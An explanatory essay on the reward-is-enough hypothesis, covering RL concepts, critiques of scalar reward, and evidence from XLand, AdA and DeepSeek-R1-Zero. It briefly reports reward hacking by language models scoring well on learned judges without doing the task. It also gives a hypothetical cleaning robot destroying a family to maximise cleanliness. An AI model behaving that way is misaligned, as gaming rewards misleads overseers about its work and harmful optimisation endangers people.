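# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the objections that scalar reward cannot ground agency

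## What do reward, goal and agent mean in reinforcement learning?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed it in *Reward is enough* (2021). All four work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring high reward. Reward is a single number that the system receives at each step. Some critics object that one number cannot stand for several goals, others that no reward can capture certain goals, and others that a reward set by somebody else is not a goal the system has.

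Much of this dispute depends on what the words reward, goal and agent mean. Reinforcement learning researchers give each a technical meaning that implies much less than the everyday one.

### The loop of action and reward

Researchers describe a reinforcement learning problem as an exchange between an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. This produces the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂ and so on. Verbs like "selects" are shorthand, since the agent may be a few lines of code that turn one list of numbers into another.

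In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) describe an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go home and recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it collects, −3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it, and 0 otherwise.

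A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. A learning algorithm changes the policy in response to the rewards the agent receives.

What the algorithm tries to increase is the return, which is the rewards added up over time, and usually the later ones count for less. A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

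G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot's battery is low, and the robot searches anyway. It finds a can on each of its first two searches, and the battery dies on the third. The rewards are 1, 1 and −3, so the return is 1 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.81 × −3) = −0.53. If the robot instead goes home to recharge and then finds a can on each of two searches, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The return is then 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is higher even though the first reward is lower.

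Discounting is useful in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, so the total cannot be used to compare policies, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the same rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With a discount factor of 0, the agent's objective includes only the next reward.

The value of a state is the average return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. This can easily differ from the immediate reward. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves at random around a small grid of squares and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. It gains 10 points for leaving square A, but the move takes it to the edge of the grid, where bumps are likely, so the value of A is only 8.8. It gains 5 points for leaving square B and lands somewhere better, so the value of B is 5.3. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values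 of this kind because an action with a high immediate reward can lead to a state with a low value.

The mathematical framework for these terms is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto call this a restriction on the state, which must include everything from the past that affects the future. In real systems the agent often does not see the full state, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it may then need some form of memory. Silver and colleagues therefore use a looser formulation in which the agent chooses each action based on the whole history of observations and actions. Several formal objections to the reward hypothesis concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest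 experience.

### Where the agent ends

Reinforcement learning researchers count much less of the can-collecting robot as the agent than an outsider probably would. For Silver and colleagues, the agent is only the decision-making entity. Its body, if it has one, belongs to the environment, as do its sensors and the motors that carry out its actions. They treat animals the same way. In their squirrel example, the brain is the decision-making system, and it receives sensations from the body and sends commands to it.

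The reward signal is also part of the environment. Silver and colleagues define a reward as a special observation, a single number, that the environment emits at every step to measure progress towards a goal. Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it, and this includes reward. They grant that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they still count the computation as external because it defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it at will would have no task left. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, so an agent can know exactly how its environment works and still fail at its task, as a person can with a Rubik's cube.

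This convention matters for the objection that reward comes from outside. If "outside" means only the environment's side of the diagram, then the squirrel's hunger is outside the squirrel-brain just as the can count is outside the robot's controller. A critic who thinks that hunger belongs to the squirrel but the can count doesn't belong to the robot needs to identify a further difference that the diagram doesn't show.

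There is also no single correct place to draw the line between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions begin at the pedals and wheel, at the tyres on the road, at the muscles, or at the choice of where to drive. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considered a program that processes its input before learning from it. The processing step can be assigned to either the agent or the environment, and the best achievable values generally differ depending on the choice, even though many algorithms behave identically either way. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) notes that in a program written as one long series of instructions, it is not always clear which lines are the agent.

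The reward is separate from the decision-maker, so a designer can change it without changing anything else. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) separates the environment, which fixes where the agent is and what it can do, from the task, which adds a goal, so one environment can support any number of tasks. If a designer gives the robot −1 for each can it collects, the same machine in the same office has, in the technical sense, the goal of leaving cans alone. Actions can be physical, but they can also be calls to other software or the pieces of text that a language model generates.

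An extrinsic reward is for a result that the designer wants in the environment, such as a collected can. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own learning, predictions or control; one example is a bonus for reaching situations that the agent predicted badly. Under the convention above, both are calculated outside the decision-maker.

### Three claims about reward

Researchers have made three different claims about reward, sometimes without intending to, and treating evidence for one as evidence for another has caused a lot of confusion.

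The reward hypothesis is the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be adequately understood as maximising the expected total, over time, of a "received scalar signal", the reward. "Scalar" means a single number, and "expected" means on average, where chance plays a part. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the hypothesis to Sutton in 2004, as most of the literature does, though Sutton and Barto, in the notes to their chapter, credit Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, with suggesting it to them. According to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the hypothesis was at first meant to organise thinking about goals, and the field later came to treat it as a presupposition.

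A reward can easily express a goal other than the one its designer had in mind. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. A robot that wanders for an hour before finding the exit gets the same return as one that walks straight out, so the reward does not favour speed. A discount factor of 0.9 fixes this by making an escape on the third step worth 0.81 and an escape on the tenth about 0.39. A penalty of 1 for every step also works. Such fixes help make the reward hypothesis plausible, but they cannot show that every goal can be expressed as a reward. The hypothesis is about what rewards can represent, so the relevant evidence is mathematical. Someone has to define "goal" precisely and then either prove that a suitable reward always exists or find a goal for which none does.

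The 2021 hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one goal. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which is the speculation that rewards can represent all goals. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to perceive, remember and plan. They also concede that any behaviour can be induced by choosing a reward to produce it, so an agent that learns grammar from a reward for grammatical sentences would not support their hypothesis. Better evidence would be an agent that is trained on a simple reward in a rich environment and develops a broad set of abilities that nobody rewarded directly. Testing for this requires experiments, and perhaps the study of animals.

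*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that if reward captures all goals, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals (John McCarthy's definition), then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. The inference is fair, but it applies only to a complete solution of reinforcement learning. It doesn't establish whether training on a particular reward would also produce language or social skill.

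The remaining claim is that training on reward gives a system goals of its own. Neither hypothesis includes it, though textbook language makes it easy to infer. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's goal is to maximise the total reward it receives. This defines a problem, and a definition cannot establish whether a trained system itself pursues the reward, the cans or nothing. In the same section, they call the reward signal "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved", where "you" is the designer. Silver and colleagues say explicitly that they do not examine the nature of the agent, but the problem it has to solve.

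Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, which the agent holds, from objective goals, which a designer holds for it. But in both cases they take the preferences as given and ask whether a reward can represent them, so their result does not explain how a system would come to have preferences. To explain that, we would want to know how a trained system behaves in situations unlike its training, and how it behaves when somebody changes or removes the reward. We would also need an account of what makes a goal a system's own, which no experiment will provide.

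The claims can fail separately. Even if some goal had no matching reward, other rewards might still be enough to produce general intelligence. And a program could acquire every ability on the 2021 list without having a goal in any sense philosophers would accept.

### Thin and thick agents

The word "agent" also has a thin sense and a richer one. In the thin sense, an agent is anything that turns observations into actions. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition, which covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Formally, an agent is a function from histories to actions. According to *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), this definition ignores all the mechanisms that might produce the behaviour.

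In reinforcement learning, an agent receives observations and emits actions, while an environment receives actions and emits observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) remarks that swapping these labels turns every environment into an agent. On this definition, the office is as much an agent as the robot that moves around it. The definition works well for proving theorems, but it doesn't require an agent to have a goal.

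In the thick sense, an agent must have goals of its own. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes its conditions for agency largely from the philosophers and cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It must be the source of its own actions, like a bird flapping its wings and unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. It must also have goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its environment, and steer its experience according to them.

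The condition about goals causes the most trouble. Abel and colleagues, who include Precup and Singh from the 2021 paper, observe that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour, has a mathematical version of this problem. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has a goal, and so whether it is an agent, depends on a standard that the observer brings. Sutton took a similar view in 2016. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*, a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding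 its behaviour, an idea that Sutton borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Abel and colleagues say themselves that this is an argument rather than a theorem. It is strongest where the observer can only watch. They acknowledge that behaviour underdetermines reward without intervention, and an experimenter who heats the room will soon tell the broken thermostat from a working one. Intervention cannot settle whether 20 degrees is the working thermostat's own goal or only the goal of whoever set the dial. On the observer-relative view, that question has no answer until somebody sets a standard. Enactivists, who hold that mind arises from the activity by which a living being maintains itself, think it already has an answer, because things go well or badly for an organism whether or not anyone describes it.

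## What does the reward-is-enough hypothesis claim?

Silver and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, vol. 299, article 103535) hypothesise that intelligence, with all its abilities, can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in ...". They mean that the abilities help the agent get reward, and that this explains why it has them.

AI researchers have often given each ability its own goal, which might be labelling objects in a picture correctly for vision or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think this approach describes what an ability does without explaining why anything would have it. A score for correct labels can measure how well an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but the animal needs to tell them apart to avoid being eaten. Separate goals also leave researchers to work out how to combine the abilities afterwards.

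### From rich environments to many abilities

The argument is that the natural world is complex, so an agent in it needs many different abilities to get a lot of reward. Any behaviour that maximises reward there must therefore show those abilities, even if nobody rewarded them separately.

To minimise hunger, for instance, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts and handle them. It does better if it stores some for later, which requires planning, and remembers where they are. Since other animals steal nuts, it also helps to bluff about where the stores are, which takes some social intelligence.

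The paper's other main example is a kitchen robot with a reward for cleanliness, which a person might judge by looking in occasionally. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they go. It could also use language to predict a mess from a conversation, and social skill to persuade young children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues conclude that behaviour that maximises cleanliness "must" yield all these abilities.

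Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan, disputes the "must". In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) points out that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family, so that nobody would make a mess again. He is right that maximising a reward requires only the abilities that the best available strategy uses, and the designer may not have thought of that strategy. But the robot would still need to perceive, move and plan very well to carry out this plan. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that a simple reward produces the abilities we want than to the idea that it produces intelligence.

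Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward has little effect on whether intelligence appears. They imagine an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it might need to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move pebbles. It might also use vehicles, quarry rock to shape new pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised its pain would need much the same skills as one that minimised hunger. Different rewards and environments could still produce different forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees.

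The pebble example depends heavily on the word "maximise". An agent that stops improving once it can pick up forty pebbles a day from the nearest beach has no use for a corporation. The example shows what a nearly perfect pebble collector would need, but not whether a real learner would ever become that good.

### Social intelligence, language and general intelligence

"Reward is enough" applies the same reasoning to several abilities, including perception, imitation and generalisation.

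Silver and colleagues suggest that social intelligence can come from a single agent maximising its own reward while treating everyone else as part of its environment. An agent that can predict and influence others will usually get more reward, so social intelligence should develop wherever other agents affect that reward. Researchers often formalise social intelligence with game theory instead, looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

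This can also work better than playing an equilibrium, because the agent can exploit its opponents' mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages 0 against any opponent if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. But if an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an agent that always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. If the opponent adapts, the agent may have to play randomly instead, and "Reward is enough" allows for this too.

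The philosopher Patricia Churchland told TechTalks (*DeepMind scientists*, 2021) that she tended to see the paper as a milestone, but that its account of social life concentrated on personal gain and neglected attachment. Mammals and birds put themselves in great danger to protect their young. She suggested extending the reward to cover "me-and-mine". The formalism allows this, since a reward can be any number, but care for offspring then becomes an assumption of the theory, when we might have wanted the theory to explain it.

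Silver and colleagues acknowledge the success of systems that learn to predict text from a large body of writing, but they doubt that prediction alone produces everything people do with language. People talk while doing other things, such as carrying an awkward object together, and they talk to get results, as when a salesperson learns which words sell more. No body of text can cover every future situation, such as a new disease or a rival's new grievance. On the reward-is-enough view, an agent learns language because using it increases the agent's reward. For example, understanding the word "danger" helps the agent avoid harm, and being able to negotiate for food gets it more to eat.

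Glukhov thinks this explains only the most primitive uses of language, because literature, philosophy and science bring uncertain rewards and can require great sacrifices from the people who produce them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) concede more in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that maximising a single number is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and the development of some language, but object that it cannot account for the full complexity of human language, in which speakers often have several conflicting aims.

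General intelligence is the most ambitious case. Researchers sometimes measure it by testing a system on many separate tasks. Silver and colleagues propose that one reward in one sufficiently complex environment would be enough, because the environment would supply the variety. An animal has to forage, fight and flee, and each of these is a subgoal of whatever its overall reward is. An artificial agent rewarded for preserving its battery might need just as wide a range of subgoals if its environment were rich enough.

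### The conjecture about learning

The claims so far are about agents that maximise reward, however they came to do it. Silver and colleagues call an agent "good" if it does this well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". Their hypothesis could be true even if nobody ever found out how to build such an agent.

"Reward is enough" separately conjectures that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will, in practice, develop general intelligence when placed in complex environments. If an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to get more reward, it should eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly calls for. The paper also argues that a designer could not program all the necessary behaviour in advance, because different lives require different knowledge. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, might hunt or farm, and might go blind or deaf. As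 evidence that this kind of learning works, the paper cites systems such as AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, though it notes that these environments are far narrower than the natural world.

In "Reward is Enough", David Silver and his co-authors offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency (how much experience a learner needs). An agent that took a million lifetimes to learn to speak would be consistent with the hypothesis but would have no practical use. They say the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's inductive biases (built-in assumptions that make some things easier to learn than others). They also accept that environments could be constructed in which learning fails.

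*Reward is enough* also doesn't explain how to build the agent. The agent might improve its policy directly, or it might learn to predict future rewards, build a model of the world and plan with it. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen José Hanson asked Sutton whether the paper should have covered how agents make models. Sutton said it couldn't, because the paper was about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

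This makes the claim much more modest than the title suggests, and it means that Silver and colleagues agree with some of their critics. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough if there were no time limit, just as monkeys typing forever may eventually produce any given text. The comparison is unfair to reinforcement learning, because the monkeys do not learn from partial successes. But the time learning takes is a real problem, which Silver and colleagues leave open.

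### Prediction, imitation and fixed data

The paper also argues that several rival approaches could not be enough. Its simplest argument is that prediction "in isolation" cannot produce goal-directed behaviour, because a system that predicts its observations perfectly still has no basis for choosing one action over another.

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples paired with the right answers, and for many abilities those answers are things people have said or done. Silver and colleagues accept that one might imagine all human abilities emerging from enough human data. They object that such a system could not optimise for non-human goals in non-human environments and might be limited to behaviour people already know.

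"Reward is enough" makes a similar objection to offline learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of data without acting. A huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to reveal how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts can try things not in the record, find out which of its beliefs are wrong, and collect data about the problem it currently faces.

These arguments are weaker than they might seem. A squirrel acting at random would almost never build a nut harvester either, so rarity is a problem for trial and error too. Acting has the advantage of letting an agent improve in small steps and gather new data after each one, but this helps only if a path of small improvements exists. The argument against prediction doesn't apply to a system that combines predictions with some rule for choosing actions. Silver and colleagues themselves say that agents can use predictions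 to plan, and that watching others can speed up learning. A system that first learned from human data and then improved by trial and error would fit their hypothesis.

### Is the argument circular?

Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the hypothesis is circular. On his reading, "Reward is enough" defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at this by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to the Molière character who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton came close to conceding the point when he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

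The charge of circularity is fair for intelligence as a whole but much weaker for the individual abilities. We can define language or memory without mentioning reward, and it is not true by definition that a good pebble collector needs to persuade people, since we could discover that the best one never speaks.

The hypothesis is hard to test. Roitblat calls it vague and circular, and one could go further and call it unfalsifiable. If an agent got a very high reward without developing language, a defender could say that its environment did not require language. If a learner stopped improving, a defender could say that it was not powerful enough. Either reply might be correct. The hypothesis can fail a test only if someone says beforehand which abilities an environment requires and then looks for agents that score highly without them. Finding such an agent would refute the claim about that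 environment but not the general hypothesis.

The same difficulty arises with the rewards of people and animals. Hanson described experiments from the 1970s in which animals pressed a lever for food. When researchers put a bowl of free food in the cage, the animals mostly ignored it and kept pressing. So they were not maximising food alone, and a defender of the hypothesis has to look for a further reward. Sutton answered that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include understanding the world for its own sake. He added that he would keep the idea that reward is a single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it means evidence against any particular reward will not count against reward maximisation in general.

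Sutton had a better answer to the complaint that many activities seem to have no reward at all. Roitblat recalls an example from the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of language. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume, without evidence, that some feature of the painting had previously led to a reward for that word. Hanson raised a similar worry about singing, dancing and writing. Sutton replied that a chess program gets no reward until the game ends, but it learns a value function, a running prediction of the final reward. Suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and a move raises the program's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. The learning algorithm treats the increase of 0.2 as an improvement, although no reward has arrived. Similarly, saying "Dutch" need never have been rewarded, provided that the speaker learned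 to talk because talking led to something that was, though what that was remains unknown.

Roitblat also doubts that every ability exists because it is useful. He borrows an argument from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin about the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. Building a dome on arches always creates these spaces, though at St Mark's they look as if the architect designed them for the decoration. Some mental abilities could likewise be by-products of others. The 2021 paper's examples are all abilities with an obvious use, so they don't help us tell a useful ability from a by-product.

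### Behaviourism and economic man

Glukhov argues that the hypothesis revives two theories that failed. One is behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an organism's history of stimuli, responses and reinforcement. The other is *Homo economicus*, economists' model of a person who rationally maximises wealth.

Silver and colleagues anticipated the comparison with behaviourism and replied that reinforcement learning allows an agent to construct and use internal state, such as memories and predictions. Glukhov answered that even Skinner did not deny that organisms have internal states; he only treated them as secondary to the organism's history. In the AIhub conversation, Sutton said that behaviourists would not let anyone talk about what was inside the mind, whereas "AI is all about what's inside". He also admitted that he had not studied the old controversy carefully.

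Sutton is right about reinforcement learning as a field, since its researchers spend most of their time on value functions, models and other internal components. But the 2021 hypothesis deliberately sets those components aside, because it is meant to hold for any agent that maximises reward. It is therefore closer to behaviourism than its proposers' own research is. This resemblance doesn't make the hypothesis false. Behaviourism ran into trouble partly because it tried to explain behaviour without describing mental processes, whereas Silver and colleagues leave room for others to describe them.

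Glukhov bases the comparison with economic man on entrepreneurs and criminals. He says the typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing from innovating, and criminals often earn less over a lifetime than they would have earned legally. He argues that people would behave differently if they maximised reward. This argument treats reward as income, which Silver and colleagues never do. An entrepreneur might also value independence or a sense of calling. Glukhov anticipates this reply and objects that once we add such things, we can no longer say what entrepreneurs are maximising or how they would know. His objection has force, but it repeats the problem of unknown rewards, and the comparison with economic man adds little to it.

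Glukhov also argues that most people start too few companies to learn from experience what founding one pays on average, so they rely on habits, norms and rules of thumb. An agent could have acquired such rules earlier, through evolution or from other people. Silver and colleagues allow for both sources, but if the rules came from either, the individual's own trial and error explains less of the behaviour.

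### Is it the environment that does the work?

In his TechTalks essay, Roitblat argues that reward can only select among behaviours that are already available. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however much reward is on offer. The designers of artificial systems supply the possible actions, the form of the input and often the rules of the task, as they did for AlphaZero. He thinks most of the intelligence lies in this design work, and that a general intelligence would have to work out for itself how to represent a problem.

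Selection can build new behaviour out of old actions if the learner gets useful feedback along the way, just as a writer can use a keyboard's fixed set of keys to produce sentences nobody has written before. But the possible actions have to be supplied in advance, and "Reward is enough" (2021) takes them as given, along with the agent's sensors and the rest of the environment.

Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge must be in place before learning begins. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They say that evolution supplies such knowledge in animals and designers supply it in machines. They grant that an agent's particular experiences shape the abilities it develops. So they don't claim that reward could produce intelligence without a suitable environment and a capable learner, although their title can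 be read that way.

If, as in the pebble example, almost any reward would produce intelligence in a rich enough world, the choice of reward cannot explain why one agent becomes intelligent and another doesn't. The same +1 per pebble would produce very little intelligence in a room containing only one pebble. The difference has to come from the environment and the learner's built-in structure. Reward still determines which features of the environment matter to the agent and gives it a reason to act on what it knows.

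Precup, who co-teaches a reinforcement learning course at McGill University, suggests a different title for the paper in her lecture slides, "Interaction + Goals are enough". The slides describe the argument of Silver and colleagues as a "thought experiment". They classify the natural world, and perhaps some simulated environments, as rich enough, but most of the environments that reinforcement learning researchers use as "definitely NOT rich enough". If so, an agent's failure to develop general abilities in one of those environments is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

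## Has maximising reward produced general abilities in practice?

If most research environments are too simple to test the 2021 conjecture, the best evidence should come from projects that built richer ones. DeepMind published two large projects of this kind, in 2021 and 2023. Language models are harder to interpret as evidence, because they have very broad abilities but learned most of them by predicting text that people wrote.

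### Games and simulated worlds

AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues' main example, gets a reward only at the end of a game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and found it very hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all three from the one reward. It also learned to balance influence against territory, an ability nobody had formalised satisfactorily. In chess, the same algorithm learned different abilities, such as keeping its pieces mobile.

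One simple reward can produce several abilities that nobody rewarded separately. But these abilities are all for playing a single board game, and DeepMind had to retrain the program from scratch for chess.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tried to train an agent that could play games it had never seen. They built XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. A goal in XLand combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow sphere", using "and", "or" and "not". The agent receives its goal and a first-person view of the world. At each of 900 steps, it gets a reward of 1 if the goal is met and 0 if it isn't.

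The final agent got some reward on every test task that a person could have solved. It could play hide and seek and capture the flag, although it hadn't trained on either game. The researchers also put it in a world where its target was on a higher floor and there was no ramp, a situation it had never faced in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it.

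"Some reward" is a low standard, since one successful step out of 900 is enough. The agent also failed several hand-designed tasks. It could not build more than one ramp. It fell into chasms it couldn't climb out of, probably because its training worlds had no inescapable places. When another player was following it, it failed to lead that player to a particular floor.

The agent learned to do this after 30 minutes of extra training on the task. On a range of hand-designed tasks, it averaged 39% of the highest conceivable reward with no extra training and 77% after the extra 30 minutes. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes averaged about 9% and got no reward on most of the tasks. So the broad training had taught the first agent things that carried over to new problems.

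Reward alone didn't produce this result. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks failed, so the researchers added a program that kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time. They trained five generations of agents, and each generation began by partly imitating the best agent of the one before. To encourage exploration in the first two generations, they also changed the reward so that the agent earned it by meeting a goal, undoing it, and meeting it again. Without the task selection and the altered reward, the agent learned nothing useful.

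DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended this work in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They added rules to XLand that the agent might have to discover. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent, called AdA, had several attempts at each task and remembered earlier ones, so it could experiment first and then use what it had found. Its network weights did not change during these attempts, because training had taught it to learn using only its memory.

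AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose at least as steeply as those of human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have held them back. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation the team describes as extremely rare in XLand.

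AdA also depended on careful task selection and on imitating a smaller agent early in training. Agents of the same size scored higher on the tests when the team increased the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion. This fits the view that much of an agent's general ability comes from a rich and varied environment.

Neither agent learned from human examples, so these experiments test the conjecture about learning fairly directly, and they support part of it. Both agents learned to experiment when they didn't know what to do, though nobody had written a reward for experimenting. But they failed worst on problems that were rare or absent in training. Silver and colleagues would expect this, because they predict only the abilities that an agent repeatedly needs in its environment. They also hoped that one reward in one complex world would be enough, whereas DeepMind's researchers had to generate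 an enormous number of goals and worlds. The agents never needed conversation or science in XLand, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a richer world would have produced those abilities.

### A learning rule that people did not design

Roitblat objected that designers supply most of the intelligence in such systems. For example, they supply the learning rule, which determines how an agent's policy and predictions change after each experience. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, had a computer find this rule instead.

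The method has two levels of learning. At the first, many agents learn to play in many environments, all using the same learning rule. At the second, the method repeatedly adjusts that rule so that agents using it get more reward. The resulting rule outperformed every existing hand-designed one on a standard set of Atari video games. It had agents make predictions that no designer had specified, some of which signalled that large rewards were about to arrive.

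According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule also worked on sets of games not used to discover it, and a second rule, discovered using a wider range of environments, was stronger still. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues had already shown the idea working on a smaller scale. They found a rule using only toy problems, and agents trained with it could still learn to play Atari games to some extent.

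These results weaken Roitblat's objection. A search driven by reward produced a learning rule, which people had always had to devise themselves, and it outperformed the rules they had designed. But people still chose the environments, the networks and the form that a rule could take. A better rule for learning games is useful evidence about how to maximise reward, but it is little evidence about whether doing so leads to general intelligence.

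### Rewarding language models for correct answers

The systems with the broadest abilities are language models, which first learn to predict the next token, a short piece of text, in a huge body of writing. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. This training gives a model grammar, a lot of factual knowledge and some ability to reason before it receives any reward.

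This is a problem for the idea that these abilities arise from maximising reward. A defender could reply that people wrote the text, and that people learned to speak and reason because it was useful to them. That may be true, but then reward produced the abilities in people, and the model got them by copying.

Developers then add reinforcement learning. In one widely used form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running the model's code on a set of tests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) describes this kind of training as pivotal to language models' reasoning.

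The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and then in *Nature* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). DeepSeek started with the version of DeepSeek-V3 that had only learned to predict text and skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple format. The reasoning before the answer could take any form.

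For each question, the model produces 16 responses. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, leaving aside the reward for format. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make responses like the correct ones more likely and responses like the wrong ones less likely.

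If all 16 responses are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore has to get some answers right before this training can help it. A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because when two beginners play each other, one of them usually wins, so there is something to learn from the first game. In mathematics, what the model has learned from human text lets it produce its first correct answers.

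From that start, training with the reward raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. (Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0%.) Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers and took the most common one. The model's responses also became much longer. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it did so. No one had shown it examples of checking its work or changing approach during the reinforcement learning.

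R1-Zero was less impressive outside problems with checkable answers. It mixed English and Chinese within responses, its reasoning was hard to read, and it had limited ability to write or answer open-ended questions. To make the more useful model R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, more training on examples of both reasoning and other tasks, and rewards from models it had trained to judge helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek didn't use these kinds of models to judge reasoning problems because it had found that they led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

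R1-Zero is strong evidence that reward can greatly improve reasoning without human solutions to copy. It is much weaker evidence for the 2021 hypothesis, because the model already had broad abilities before it was trained with reward, and rewarding correct answers mainly improved its performance on tasks that have correct answers.

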